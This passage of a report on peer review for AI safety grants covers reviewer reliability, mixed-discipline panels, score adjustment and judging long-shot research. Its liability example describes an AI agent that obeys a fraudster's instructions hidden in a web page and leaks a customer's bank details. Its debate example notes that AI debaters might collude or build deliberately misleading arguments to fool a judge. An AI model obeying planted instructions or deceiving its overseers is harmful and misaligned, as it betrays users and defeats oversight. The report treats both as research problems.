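| Erosheva and colleagues | NIH, all qualities | 0.34 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | Four Norwegian funders | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Forscher and colleagues | NIH, all eventually funded | About 0.08 |
| Pier and colleagues (2018) | NIH, all eventually funded | 0 |

Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, studied 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. They found an inter-rater reliability of 0.26 for a single review, which falls between the extremes.

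Range restriction is a good reason to reject the claim that reviewers can't agree about anything, but it may not explain the whole gap. Erosheva and colleagues selected the best proposals using the same scores whose reliability they were measuring, which narrows the spread of average scores more than selection by an earlier NIH panel would. Although NIH eventually funded all 48 proposals in Forscher's study, half were early versions that it had turned down. If reviewers' errors were equally large in both studies, range restriction could explain the gap only if the variance in quality among those 48 proposals was about a sixth of that among NIH applications in general. That is possible, but it would be a large reduction.

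Even if range restriction explains the gap, the low figures matter to a funder choosing among good proposals. AISI's first stage covered the full range of applications, so its reviewers could probably agree on many of the weak ones. The 101 shortlisted proposals would have been much more alike, so reviewers would probably have agreed less about which 60 to fund.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity of grant*, point out that the existing data can't show how well reviewers could make such fine distinctions, because NIH asks them to score against the full range. At the second stage, a funder could instead ask reviewers, for example, to compare the shortlisted proposals directly. They might then distinguish between proposals that would all get a 2 or a 3 on a general scale.

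### Separating error from useful difference

Another defence of disagreement is that funders choose reviewers for their different expertise. If a machine-learning researcher likes a proposal for monitoring AI systems and a lawyer points out that the monitoring would be illegal, their scores should differ. A funder that picked only reviewers who agree could miss the legal problem.

This defence is weaker when reviewers have the same expertise. Pier and colleagues used cancer researchers to judge cancer research, and their panels still reached different results. To find out how much disagreement is useful, a funder would need at least two reviewers from each field for the same proposal. Suppose two machine-learning researchers and two lawyers score a proposal from 1 to 9:

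| | Machine-learning researchers | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between fields | 2 and 3 | 7 and 8 |
| Difference between individuals | 2 and 8 | 3 and 7 |

In both rows the average is 5 and the scores are widely spread. In the top row, reviewers with the same training agree, so the gap between the fields probably reflects something real about the proposal. In the bottom row, training doesn't explain the spread, and a different pair of lawyers might have given quite different scores. Either pattern could arise by chance on one proposal, so the funder would have to check whether it recurs across many.

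Even the pattern in the bottom row isn't necessarily error. One of the machine-learning researchers may have spotted a flaw that the other missed, or the two may disagree about whether experiments on today's models say much about future ones. Three further kinds of data would help to tell these cases apart:

- **Repeat scores.** Some reviewers score the same proposal again after a few months, without seeing their first score. If a reviewer's own scores differ widely, much of the disagreement is noise. Schmaling and Gallo note that most research on reliability has looked at agreement between reviewers instead.
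- **Separate scores and reasons for each criterion.** These show whether two reviewers disagree about a fact, such as whether a method has already failed, or about how much importance should count.
- **Scores before and after an exchange of written comments.** If a reviewer changes a score after learning a specific fact, the first disagreement came from missing information. If everyone moves towards the most senior person without giving a reason, social pressure is a more likely cause.

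Whether either reviewer's view predicts the project's later results is a further test, but it takes years.

A funder could run a small version of this study during an ordinary call. If two reviewers from each of two fields scored each of 30 proposals, it would need 120 reviews, plus perhaps 30 repeat scores. The studies described here did not use proposals from AI safety calls, so even a small trial would give funders in the field a better basis for choosing the number of reviewers.

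If most of the disagreement is noise, the funder should collect more reviews and average them. If it comes from differences in expertise, averaging can hide the most important information. A proposal scored 2 by a machine learning reviewer and 8 by a lawyer would average 5, the same as one both considered mediocre, and the panel would need to see the objection before deciding.

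## Comparing proposals from computer science, law and economics

When a computer scientist scores a proposal low and a lawyer scores it high, they may disagree about the proposal or about what good research is. The 2015 competition's panel had to rank Asaro's book on liability against Aiken's software for provably sound reasoning, though specialists would judge the two by quite different standards.

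### One problem, three proposals

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to deal with its suppliers. The agent follows instructions that a fraudster has hidden in a web page and sends the fraudster a customer's bank details. The customer loses money and could seek compensation from the company or the agent's developer. Three teams apply for grants to study who should pay.

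The computer scientists propose a new way to log what an AI agent does. They would stage 500 incidents with known causes and compare how often an investigator identifies the right cause from the new log and from the logs companies keep now. They would also try to prove that nobody can alter the log without leaving a trace. A reviewer from their field would want the staged incidents to include some that the team had not used to design the log, and some involving attackers who know how the log works.

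A legal scholar proposes an article on whether courts should treat the agent like an employee, whose employer often has to pay for harm the employee does at work, or like a product, whose maker may have to pay for harm caused by a defect. This is doctrinal research, which has no hypothesis or data. It uses statutes and past decisions to work out what the law is and how best to extend it. Another lawyer reviewing the proposal would check whether the scholar deals with the decisions that count against her argument, and whether a judge could apply her rule without upsetting settled law.

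Two economists propose a model in which the developer and the company each decide how much to spend on precautions. They would compare a rule that makes the developer pay for all harm with one that makes it pay only if it was careless. To test the model, they would use insurance claims from US states that changed their liability rules for an older technology, and from similar states that did not. An economist would ask whether the conclusions hold under small changes to the assumptions, and whether something other than the law could explain any change in claims.

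Reviewers from the other two fields could easily undervalue each proposal:

| Reviewer | Computer science proposal | Law proposal | Economics proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientist | – | Sees no experiment and concludes that there is no method | Dismisses the model as too simple, though the simplicity is what isolates the incentive |
| Lawyer | Sees little value in an error rate that settles no legal question | – | Misses how hard it is to show that a law caused the change in claims |
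| Economist | Sees useful engineering with no general lesson, and misses security flaws | Treats a close reading of cases as opinion because it predicts nothing | – |

Outsiders can also notice problems that specialists overlook. The lawyer might point out that the log would show what caused the harm but not whether the company could have foreseen it, which often matters in court. The computer scientist might point out that the economists assume a court can see who was careless, which the logs may not show. A funder therefore has good reason to collect outsiders' comments on how useful a result would be, even if it ignores their views on technique.

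The wording of a call can favour one field too. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute invited lawyers to study liability, but its criteria referred to "scientific rigor" and "scientific return per dollar". It also asked applicants to state what they would produce and in which year, giving publications, algorithms, software and events as examples. A legal scholar might promise one article in the third year, which would seem like little beside yearly software releases.

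Work that applies one field's methods to another's problem is even harder to place. According to UK AISI, the economics project that Bergemann and Morris lead for the Alignment Project includes work on "memory design", the study of what an AI system should remember or deliberately forget. An economist can check whether the conclusions follow from the model, but someone who builds AI systems is needed to judge whether real ones can forget in the way the model requires.

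### How mixed panels reach agreement

For her book *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont studied how panels deal with these differences. She and two colleagues conducted 81 interviews about 12 American panels that awarded fellowships in the humanities and social sciences. Most were with 49 panel members, usually within days of a meeting, and the rest were with programme officers and panel chairs.

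*Beyond blind faith* (Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow, 2006) describes the unwritten rules that panellists followed. Members deferred to whoever knew the subject best and did not attack the methods of other disciplines. One historian dropped her objections to a colleague's verdict when the colleague, an expert on Russia, said that eleven books in Russian already covered the topic, a claim nobody else in the room could have checked.

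Panellists also thought they should judge each proposal by the standards of its own field. *Fairness as Appropriateness* (Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow, 2009) describes an anthropologist who rated a political scientist's proposal highly because it included a lot of fieldwork for a political scientist, though she would have marked down an anthropologist for proposing the same amount.

Some standards were common to most fields. About 78% of the panellists valued close attention to the subject's complexity combined with a purely intellectual reason for studying it. However, testing general hypotheses was a standard for more than half of the social scientists but none of the humanities scholars. Panellists also admired personal qualities. In HuffPost's *A Fairness Doctrine For Academia*, Lamont lists determination, humility and audacity among those that scholars in all fields associate with excellence.

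The rules broke down in three cases. In one, a geographer wrote that she would "measure" a change. An economist expected numbers and found no plan for producing them, while a historian took the word to mean a qualitative assessment. They had seven minutes to discuss the proposal, and the historian believed the proposal won only because he "had thrown a fit", which in effect made the argument not worth continuing. In another case, a political theorist defended a philosophy proposal against three colleagues who considered themselves equally qualified to judge it, and the programme officer had to call a vote. Philosophy seems to cause particular trouble. *Michèle Lamont on Philosophers* (Harry, 2009) quotes Lamont's remark that philosophers do not believe other scholars are qualified to evaluate their work.

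Deferring to an expert does not necessarily help the expert's own field. Many panellists said they were harder on proposals from their own discipline, as the evaluators in Boudreau and Guinan's experiment were. One panel chair had found that the more Middle East specialists a panel had, the fewer Middle East proposals it funded. But historians, whose field won many awards, said they felt free to be generous to other fields, and colleagues described the two philosophers as very eager to see philosophy win something. A lone lawyer on an AI safety panel could be harder on law proposals or eager to see one funded.

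If the other eight members of a nine-person panel defer to its only lawyer on legal proposals, the panel's score is little more reliable than a single review, whether the lawyer tends to favor such proposals or oppose them. A funder that expects many legal proposals should have at least two lawyers on the panel or give substantial weight to external legal reviews.

Lamont's panellists were least rigorous when judging a proposal's importance. They treated the soundness of a method as a matter for experts, but the choice of topic more as a matter of taste. One supported a proposal about a sport and linked her interest in it to having been an elite tennis player at school. Judging topics by taste may do little harm when the aim is to reward good scholarship in general, but it is a poor way to choose research meant to reduce a particular risk. An AI safety panel therefore needs to discuss each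 proposal's theory of change explicitly.

Nearly all the panellists believed that their panels had been fair and had found the best proposals, but the interviews can't show whether they were right. The sample had 14 historians, two economists, and no lawyers or computer scientists. Lamont and colleagues did not know whether the same rules apply outside the humanities and social sciences. Computer scientists may be less willing to defer to a lawyer on a question such as whether a company could have prevented an attack, because they have relevant knowledge too.

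In *Interdisciplinary Peer Review and Interactional Expertise*, the sociologist Harry Collins argues that judging work across fields requires "interactional expertise", roughly the ability to discuss a field competently with its specialists without being able to do their research. A lawyer who has spent years advising engineers might have it. Collins doubted that rules of conduct could explain how anyone makes such judgments, but he sees a difficulty with interactional expertise too, if the reviewer acquired it in a different academic environment from the applicant's.

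### Proposals that cross fields

The computer scientists and the lawyer might do better to apply together and design a log that records the facts a court needs. But evidence from Australia suggests that applying together could lower their chances of being funded.

*Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. Applicants had to choose their project's fields from a list of 1,238 and say what percentage of the project belonged to each field they chose. The paper turned these percentages into a score from 0 to 1, using a measure ecologists had developed for species diversity. A proposal in a single field scores 0. The score rises when the fields are further apart and have more equal shares, so biology combined with art scores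 higher than biochemistry combined with genetics.

The higher the score, the less likely the proposal was to win. The fitted relationship is:

chance of funding = 1 / (1 + *e*^(1.355 + 0.403*d*))

Here *d* is the diversity score. The chance falls by more than a quarter, from about 20.5% when *d* is 0 to 14.7% when *d* is 1. Those are the two extremes, so typical proposals would differ by less.

The result held after Bromham and colleagues took account of the main research field, the type of institution and the number of researchers. Projects with more lead researchers did slightly better, so the lower success rate came from combining subjects rather than adding people. Success fell with the diversity of subjects in nearly every field, so interdisciplinary proposals don't seem to have simply had the average success rate of their component fields. If they had, researchers in fields with low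 success rates would have gained by including subjects with higher ones.

None of this shows that reviewers were biased. The proposals may have been less focused or weaker on average, and the study had no separate measure of their quality like the one Li constructed for NIH applications. Bromham and her colleagues left the cause open, but some later work, including *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021), cites the Australian result as evidence of bias.

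*How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (2011) notes that many qualitative studies had reported bias against interdisciplinary work, while the few quantitative ones disagreed. For example, an evaluation of 185 physics programmes at Dutch universities found no such bias. These were assessments of existing research, and reviewers may well be more cautious about proposed research.

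The most relevant later study, *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance*, used data on 44,419 grants from the British research councils to compare researchers whose grants crossed disciplines with similar researchers who had stayed in one. Its preprint, *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* (2021), reports that the interdisciplinary researchers won more and larger grants in the long run, although their publications had less impact. The British data include only successful applications, so this finding need not contradict the Australian result. Interdisciplinary proposals could be less likely to succeed in both countries even if the people who win such grants go on to have better careers. The Australian data are more relevant to a funder deciding how to review a proposal because they include unsuccessful applications.

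### Separate panels, mixed panels and shared reviews

A funder can respond to these differences by giving each field its own panel and a fixed budget. Lawyers then compare legal proposals with each other, which they are good at, and generous scoring in one field doesn't reduce another's funding. But the law panel may fund a mediocre project while the computer science panel rejects a better one. The funder must also decide which panel reviews joint proposals. Computer scientists may see the log designed for courts as routine engineering, and lawyers may find no legal argument in it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's separate tracks raise some of the same issues.

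One mixed panel can consider joint proposals and move money to the best work in any field, but its membership may decide the outcome. Six computer scientists and one lawyer are unlikely to be neutral when they vote on whether a technical or a legal project matters more. The computer scientists can defer to the lawyer on points of law, but that doesn't help them choose between a strong legal proposal and a strong technical one.

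The funder could instead send every proposal to reviewers from all the fields. In the earlier example of 40 shortlisted proposals, two reviewers from each of three fields would mean 240 reviews, twice as many as three reviews per proposal. Many of the extra reviews would come from people who can't judge the method. It would take less time to ask them only whether they could use the result and what would stop them. Specialists would score the method, and the panel would see their scores separately from the other reviewers' answers.

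Joint proposals should get a full review, because the risk lies partly in how the fields fit together. In *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, Bammer argues that reviewers from a single discipline may be ill-equipped to judge how a team plans to combine its different kinds of knowledge. Two good single-field reviews could therefore both miss a flaw in how the fields are combined. For the joint log, at least one reviewer should have worked on a project with both engineers and lawyers. That reviewer should check whether the lawyers would help choose what to record or only comment on it at the end.

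### Adjusting scores for each field's habits

A funder could also keep one ranking and correct the scores. One of Lamont's panellists suspected that he was giving anthropology and history lower marks, did the arithmetic, found that he was, and told the panel.

The tone of reviews also seems to differ between fields. Müller and colleagues found that in an average Swiss review of a mathematics proposal, 52.5% of the sentences were positive and 11.1% were negative. In social and political sciences, 22.1% were negative. They also cite an earlier Swiss analysis in which mathematics, physics and history received higher scores than medicine or psychology. They could not tell whether the differences in tone affected funding, and warned that reports from different fields may not be directly comparable.

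The usual correction measures how far each score is above its field's average, in units of the field's standard deviation, which describes how widely its scores are spread:

adjusted score = (score − field's mean) / field's standard deviation

Here is an invented example, on a scale where higher is better:

| | Computer science | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Field's mean score | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Field's standard deviation | 1.5 | 0.5 |
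| One proposal's score | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjusted score | 2.0/1.5 = 1.33 | 0.5/0.5 = 1.00 |

The law proposal has the higher original score, but the computer science proposal now ranks above it. This is reasonable if lawyers rarely give anything but high marks.

It is wrong if the law proposals really are better. Perhaps a few leading legal scholars applied, along with many computer scientists who had relabelled old projects. The two-point gap between the fields' averages has two possible sources:

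gap in mean scores = difference in quality + difference in generosity

The scores show only the total two-point difference, not how much of it comes from reviewers' generosity. The correction treats all of it as generosity, so a good legal proposal is penalised for competing with other good ones. Leaving aside the spread of scores, if generosity accounts for only 0.4 of the two points, the law proposal would score 7.1 on the computer scientists' scale and should still win. If generosity accounts for a whole point, the proposal would score 6.5 and should lose. The ranking changes at half a point, and the scores alone can't establish whether generosity is above or below that.

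Dividing by the standard deviation also assumes that quality varies equally in both fields. If the law proposals are similar in quality, the correction magnifies small and possibly random differences between them. The standard deviation is also hard to estimate from a small group. With 12 law proposals, an estimate of 0.5 could easily be wrong by 0.1 or more, and the two proposals in the example would tie if the standard deviation were 0.375.

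The correction also determines how much each field receives. If adjusted scores have a similar spread in each field, a single cut-off funds about the same proportion of proposals from each, so a field that sends twice as many applications gets about twice as many grants. The funder may not realise that it is allocating grants in proportion to applications.

To tell generous scoring from better proposals, the funder needs reviewers who score both fields on one scale. It could ask three or four people with Collins's interactional expertise to score a sample of ten proposals from each field. If they also rate the legal proposals about two points higher, the funder should not adjust the averages. These reviewers will have their own preferences, so their scores would only be a check. Müller and colleagues suggest that panels could discuss sample applications and agree on benchmarks before scoring.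 That might prevent some of the gap, although they describe the evidence on reviewer training as limited.

### Who should divide the money

Whether a funder should spend more on law or on computer science depends on what it thinks will go wrong with AI, so even perfectly accurate quality scores would not settle the question. A funder that mainly fears AI systems nobody knows how to control will give most of the money to technical research, while one that thinks good precautions already exist, but that companies have too little reason to pay for them, will want more work on liability and incentives. Specialist reviewers have no particular authority on how to divide the money, and they have a stake in the answer.

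The people accountable for the money, usually the funder's board, should therefore set the split and publish it with the call. They can take advice from all the fields. It also helps to compare what the next £1 million would achieve in each field, rather than how much each field matters overall. Law may be very important but have few people ready to do good work on AI, or it may be cheap to support because legal scholars mostly need time. If companies already pay for much of the technical research, a grant there may add less.

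The Future of Life Institute let the applications it received influence how it divided its 2015 funding between fields. A funder that does this doesn't have to pay for weak work to fill a quota. However, the number of applications depends partly on the size of each field and where the funder advertised, and the funder still has to compare quality between fields. UK AISI announced awards in mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields without saying whether it had reserved money for any of them.

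A compromise is to fix most of the split and hold some money back. With £20 million, a board might assign £10 million to computer science and £3 million each to law and economics, and keep £4 million for joint proposals and strong work just below a field's cut-off. Each panel would submit its best unfunded proposals with a page on what the result would change and who would use it. The board would then have to compare perhaps ten projects directly, using the experts' verdicts on soundness, and could publish the reasons for its choices.

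## Judging speculative and long-horizon research

Even within one field, a funder must choose between projects that will probably produce modest results and projects that will probably fail but could matter a great deal. Many proposals about AI systems that don't exist yet are of the second kind, and it may take ten years or more to find out how valuable the work was.

### Multiplying chance by value

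The standard way to compare a project that is likely to succeed with a long shot is by expected value, the chance of success times the value of success (*p* × *v* in the opening section's formula). The Future of Life Institute used this rule in 2015 and told applicants that it could support high-risk research if the potential benefit was also very high.

Suppose a safe project has a 60% chance of producing a benefit of 10 units, which gives it an expected value of 6. A long shot with a 2% chance of producing 500 units has an expected value of 10, so reviewers should prefer it. But if their estimates of that 2% chance range from 0.2% to 5%, their estimates of the long shot's expected value range from 1 to 25. Moving the safe project's chance by five percentage points in either direction changes its expected value only to 5.5 or 6.5. Reviewers also have little practice at telling a 0.2% chance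 from a 2% chance, because they would have to follow hundreds of such projects to learn the difference.

Picking the highest estimates makes this worse. Suppose each of 100 long shots has a 1% chance of producing 500 units of value, so each is worth 5, slightly less than the safe project, which is worth 6. Reviewers estimate the chance at 1.6% for half of them and 0.4% for the other half. The estimates are right on average, but 50 long shots now appear to be worth 8. A funder who follows the rule will choose those 50 over safe projects and lose an average of one unit of value per grant.

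Statisticians correct for this by moving each estimate towards the average for similar proposals:

adjusted estimate = *R* × estimate + (1 − *R*) × average

Here *R* is the reliability of the reviews. Suppose reviewers give such long shots an average chance of 0.5% and give this one 2%. With a single review and a reliability of 0.2, the adjusted chance is 0.8% and the proposal is worth 4. If five reviewers gave it 2% on average, reliability would rise to about 0.56 and the adjusted chance to 1.3%. The proposal would then be worth nearly 7, more than the safe project. So extra reviews are especially useful for long shots. But the correction depends on the 0.5% average being about right, and nobody has the records to check that for research on future AI.

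### How reviewers treat novelty and risk

The rule also assumes that reviewers aren't biased against unusual ideas. Many scientists believe they are. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) report a relevant experiment, run with an American medical school that was inviting ideas for research on hormone-related disease. Each of 142 evaluators scored 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, on a scale of 1 to 10 without seeing the applicants' names.

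Evaluators tend to mark down proposals close to their own work, as mentioned earlier, and the closest evaluators gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones. Because the researchers assigned proposals at random, closeness itself must have caused the difference. They think experts notice more flaws. In AI safety, a specialist's 6 may therefore be as favourable as an outsider's 7, and a proposal that only specialists can review may lose to one that outsiders review.

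To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian give each proposal about 12 standard medical keywords, then counted how many pairs of those keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Scores rose with novelty at first, then fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. In an earlier draft, they reported that doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of this drop.

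The evidence for this result is weaker than the evidence on closeness. The researchers could not randomly assign novelty to proposals, and their estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores because they lacked background data on applicants from outside the university. They also could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. If they aren't, reviewers are biased against novelty, and collecting more reviews won't correct the bias because every reviewer would share it.

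Reviewers may also be influenced more by each other's criticism than by each other's praise. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments in which 369 evaluators judged 97 medical research proposals. After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw invented scores attributed to other experts and could then revise their own. Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to theirs, those who saw lower scores lowered their own by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. The scales ran to 8 in one experiment and 9 in the other.

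The reasons evaluators gave suggest that those who saw lower scores also tended to go back and look for weaknesses. But the size of the effect is uncertain. An evaluator who had given a very high score could mostly see only lower ones, so the fairest comparison uses scores from the middle of the scale. In that range, the simplest estimate was that evaluators lowered their scores by 0.63 after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones, although the gap widened again when Lane and colleagues compared each evaluator only with themselves.

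Even the larger gap would not change an average score much. If one reviewer gives a speculative proposal 8 and another gives it 4, the average is 6. If they then see each other's scores and adjust their own as much as reviewers did in the experiment, the scores become 7.24 and 4.45, and the average falls to about 5.85. A drop that small matters only near the cut-off line. The experiments also varied the scores that evaluators saw, not how speculative the proposals were, so they don't show that speculative proposals lose more than others.

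A newer test found no such lean towards criticism. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked biomedical scientists with NIH funding to rank sets of four projects, each with a real abstract and 30 invented review scores. The scientists gave negative and positive reviews about the same weight. They also preferred projects that divided the reviewers, and would accept an average score 0.1 points worse for an increase of 1 in the variance. This preference was stronger among scientists who worked close to a project's topic than among outsiders.

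Carson's result may differ from Lane's because the participants had different roles. Lane's evaluators had already committed to a score and may have worried about looking careless. Carson's scientists acted as the funder, saw all the scores, and had no opinion of their own to defend. If so, a funder could ask a separate person to weigh the reviews and wouldn't need to find bolder reviewers. But the choices were hypothetical, and when Carson and colleagues told another group that its budget had shrunk, the group cut the projects with the most divided scores.

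### Risk and novelty are different things

A project can be novel and fairly safe, such as the first use of a reliable method on a new problem. It can also be risky and quite conventional, such as another attempt at a famous unsolved one. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, separated the two in data on 103,164 funding periods of NIH project grants between 1980 and 2015. At the end of each period the researcher could compete for a renewal. The study compared renewal rates for the riskiest tenth of grants with those for the least risky tenth:

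| Measure of risk | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|
| Results were extreme, either great successes or failures | 9.5 points lower |
| Results disrupted earlier work instead of building on it | 11.1 points lower |
| The researcher had moved away from their own past work | 6.9 points lower |
| The topic was unlike what others in the field were studying | 4.0 points lower |

Novel research, by contrast, was more likely to be renewed. In a later summary, Azoulay and Greenblatt add that the penalty for risk was larger for new investigators and tended to be larger when the research was also novel.

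The study covers only researchers who had already won a grant, and it measures how risky a project was by how it turned out. A panel that turns down a renewal after a failed first period may be reacting to the failure rather than to the risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some penalty may be reasonable but suspect the actual penalty is too large. Among the renewed grants, patents later cited the riskier ones more often.

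*Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* looked at first-time selection by the European Research Council, which the European Commission set up to support high-risk work. It found that applicants with a record of highly novel research were less likely to be selected, especially early in their careers. The same was true among applicants with excellent publications.

Timing could explain why novelty hurt in two of these studies and helped in the third. Reviewers of a first application see only a plan, while a renewal panel can see whether the unusual idea worked. If so, a new alignment idea would be most at risk in a first application. This is a guess, because the studies measured novelty in different ways and two of them looked at different funders. Azoulay (2023) has proposed using NIH's records of rejected applications to see whether the risk penalty also appears at the first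 application, and running randomised trials of new review procedures. Bento (2025), in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, registered a field experiment on one likely cause, which is that reviewers combine risk and potential return into a single score without any rule for doing so.

### Long grants to people

A funder can avoid judging risky plans by choosing people and letting them decide what to do. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared two ways of paying for biomedical research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity, picks scientists, supports them for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. NIH's standard grants pay for a particular project over a shorter period. The institute's scientists produced a larger number of highly cited papers than similar scientists with NIH money, and more of their work went in new directions.

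Azoulay and Greenblatt read this as evidence that the institute's grants encourage more risk-taking, but warn that it doesn't necessarily mean NIH reviewers punish risk. The difference could arise after the award, when scientists with secure funding can try projects that are unlikely to work. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the grants' length from that of the freedom or prestige that comes with them. Finally, the institute chose scientists who already looked exceptional. The researchers matched them with others on past achievements, but the institute may have seen promise that a publication record doesn't show.

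AI safety funders would face a further problem copying this model because many of the people they want to attract have no record in the field. Judging people can also introduce other biases. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a Canadian study in which 13.9% of men's applications and 9.2% of women's succeeded when reviewers focused on the scientist. The success rates did not differ significantly when reviewers focused on the proposed science.

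Creating a special programme for risky research may not be enough to make researchers take risks. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) discuss NIH's small exploratory grants, which researchers often use to prepare for a standard grant. Those researchers have a strong reason to publish quickly, so they are unlikely to try work that might fail. A small AI safety grant could have the same effect if the researcher's next funder wants to see papers.

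### Who should judge importance, and how strictly

One view is that reviewers should judge only whether the work is sound and leave its importance to the funder. Reviewers agree less about significance than about the applicant's record, and their doubts about a method can lower their scores for importance. They also rarely find out whether their forecasts were right. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that the ERC funded research on mRNA vaccines for cancer years before COVID-19. That research would have passed a soundness test, even though no reviewer could have predicted the use that made it famous.

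The funder can't predict the future either, as Open Philanthropy admitted when it joined the 2015 competition. Importance also depends partly on technical facts, such as whether a method could work on much larger models, which a funder's board can't settle without experts. The board can decide which outcomes it cares about, as it does when it divides money between fields, and experts can judge how likely the research is to lead to them.

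Funders can accept many failures for a few large successes, an approach that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who led Open Philanthropy, called "hits-based giving" in a 2016 essay. He compared it to venture capital, where a few very successful companies pay for all the investments that fail. A donor who insists on strong evidence or expert agreement tends to miss opportunities for large successes, because ideas that meet those standards often have other backers already.

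Fifty of the long shots described above have a total expected value of 500, compared with 300 for fifty safe projects, but there is a 36% chance that all fifty long shots fail (0.98⁵⁰). If each one's true chance of success is 0.2% rather than 2%, their total expected value is only 50, and all of them fail about 90% of the time. A funder who sees fifty failures therefore can't easily tell whether the strategy was good but unlucky or bad from the start. In either case, the programme's staff can say that they always expected most grants to fail.

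Long shots in AI safety may fail together. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that funders can absorb more risk than individual scientists because the projects they support succeed or fail largely independently. If fifty projects each have a 2% chance of success and are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 36%. Now suppose they all depend on the same assumption about future AI, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 4% chance of success, and if it is false, none can succeed. Each project's overall chance of success is still 2%, but the chance that all fifty fail rises to about 56%. A funder who takes Karnofsky's advice should therefore check that the projects don't all rely on the same assumption.

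It makes sense to check speculative proposals more strictly before funding them, because an applicant whose promises no one can test for ten years has little to lose by exaggerating. At a 0.2% chance of success, raising the claimed benefit from 500 to 5,000 raises the project's expected value from 1 to 10. Researchers may also sincerely overrate their own ideas. If a researcher does poor work on an ordinary experiment, funders will find out within a year or two, but they may never find out if the work is on a grand theory.

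Stricter review can easily become a demand for certainty, which would exclude the research the funder wanted to consider. Requiring early data and a list of yearly papers favors projects that are nearly finished, since they can easily supply both. A panel can instead be strict about the reasoning by requiring applicants to say exactly how the work would help and what would prove them wrong.

### What a panel can check today

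In an invented proposal that would fit the more theoretical end of UK AISI's list of research areas, two mathematicians ask for £450,000 over three years to study debate, a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two copies of a system argue for different answers to a question, and a less capable judge picks the winner. The hope is that exposing a false argument is easier than defending one, so a system trained to win will learn to be honest. The mathematicians want to prove when this is true.

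**Theory of change.** The proposal should set out each step between the theorem and the benefit, so that reviewers can estimate the steps separately:

| Step, assuming that the earlier ones succeed | Chance | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| The team proves a useful theorem | 30% | Mathematicians |
| Real AI systems come close to meeting its conditions | 30% | Machine-learning researchers |
| Training by debate is affordable | 50% | Engineers who train large models |
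| Developers use it | 40% | People who know the companies and their regulators |

Multiplying these invented figures gives a 1.8% chance, but the true chance could be as low as about 0.4% or as high as about 9% if each figure is off by a factor of 1.5. The estimate also leaves out other routes to a benefit, such as a theorem that leads someone to a better method. Still, the table helps the panel see where its members disagree. If a mathematician and an engineer both doubt the proposal, it shows whether they doubt the same step.

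The plan assumes that the two copies will compete, though they might cooperate to mislead the judge. It also assumes that the judge can recognise a false step once someone points it out, and that the systems will argue in language a person can follow. The applicants should write down their assumptions about future AI in a form that could turn out to be false. For example, they could write "A person can check any single step of the argument in an hour" rather than "Advanced AI will be able to reason", which is too vague to be proved wrong. A machine-learning reviewer can then say whether the more specific claim already looks doubtful.

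A dishonest debater might build an argument so long that it contains a mistake neither side can find. The team could test the idea early by spending its first nine months looking for such arguments. If it finds them in many ordinary kinds of question and can't exclude them with a reasonable extra condition, the main theorem is probably out of reach or of little use. This is a much better test than asking for a paper by the end of the first year, since the team could publish one on an easy special case. A small experiment with existing models would also help, though failure would be weaker evidence against the idea, because later systems may argue better.

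**Usefulness if the assumptions fail.** A clear counterexample would warn developers who were planning to rely on debate, and some of the mathematics might be useful elsewhere. The panel can add this to the expected value:

expected value = *p* × *v* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Here *p* and *v* are the chance and value of success, as before, and *f* is the value of what remains after a failure. If *f* is 3, the original long shot's range of 1 to 25 becomes about 4 to 28. The low estimate grows more in proportion, so the choice depends less on a probability that nobody can estimate well. A proposal that would produce nothing useful if its central assumption were wrong deserves more doubt.

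Practice in debate could do harm by making AI systems more persuasive or better at reasoning in general, which would speed up AI capabilities. The Future of Life Institute excluded projects that aimed to make AI more capable, but a project can do that without aiming to. A 5% chance of doing 100 units of harm would cancel half of a benefit worth 10 units. The panel could ask whether a developer with no interest in safety would want the result, and if so, whether the team would show it to safety researchers before publishing. The risk looks small for this proposal, because a theorem about when debate is honest does not provide a method for training a stronger model.

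False reassurance may be a larger danger. A company could cite the theorem as a guarantee for a system that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The applicants could reduce this risk by stating the conditions in plain language and offering a way to test whether a system meets them. In 2015, Open Philanthropy saw some risk of another indirect harm, that attention to the field would lead to counterproductive regulation, though it expected its grant to reduce that risk on balance.

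Based on these answers, the debate proposal is a reasonable long shot. It has a low chance of reaching its final goal, but it has a clear early test and would have some value even if it failed. A version that offered only "foundations for trustworthy superintelligence" would have the same possible benefit but neither of these advantages.

### Three-year plans in a fast-moving field

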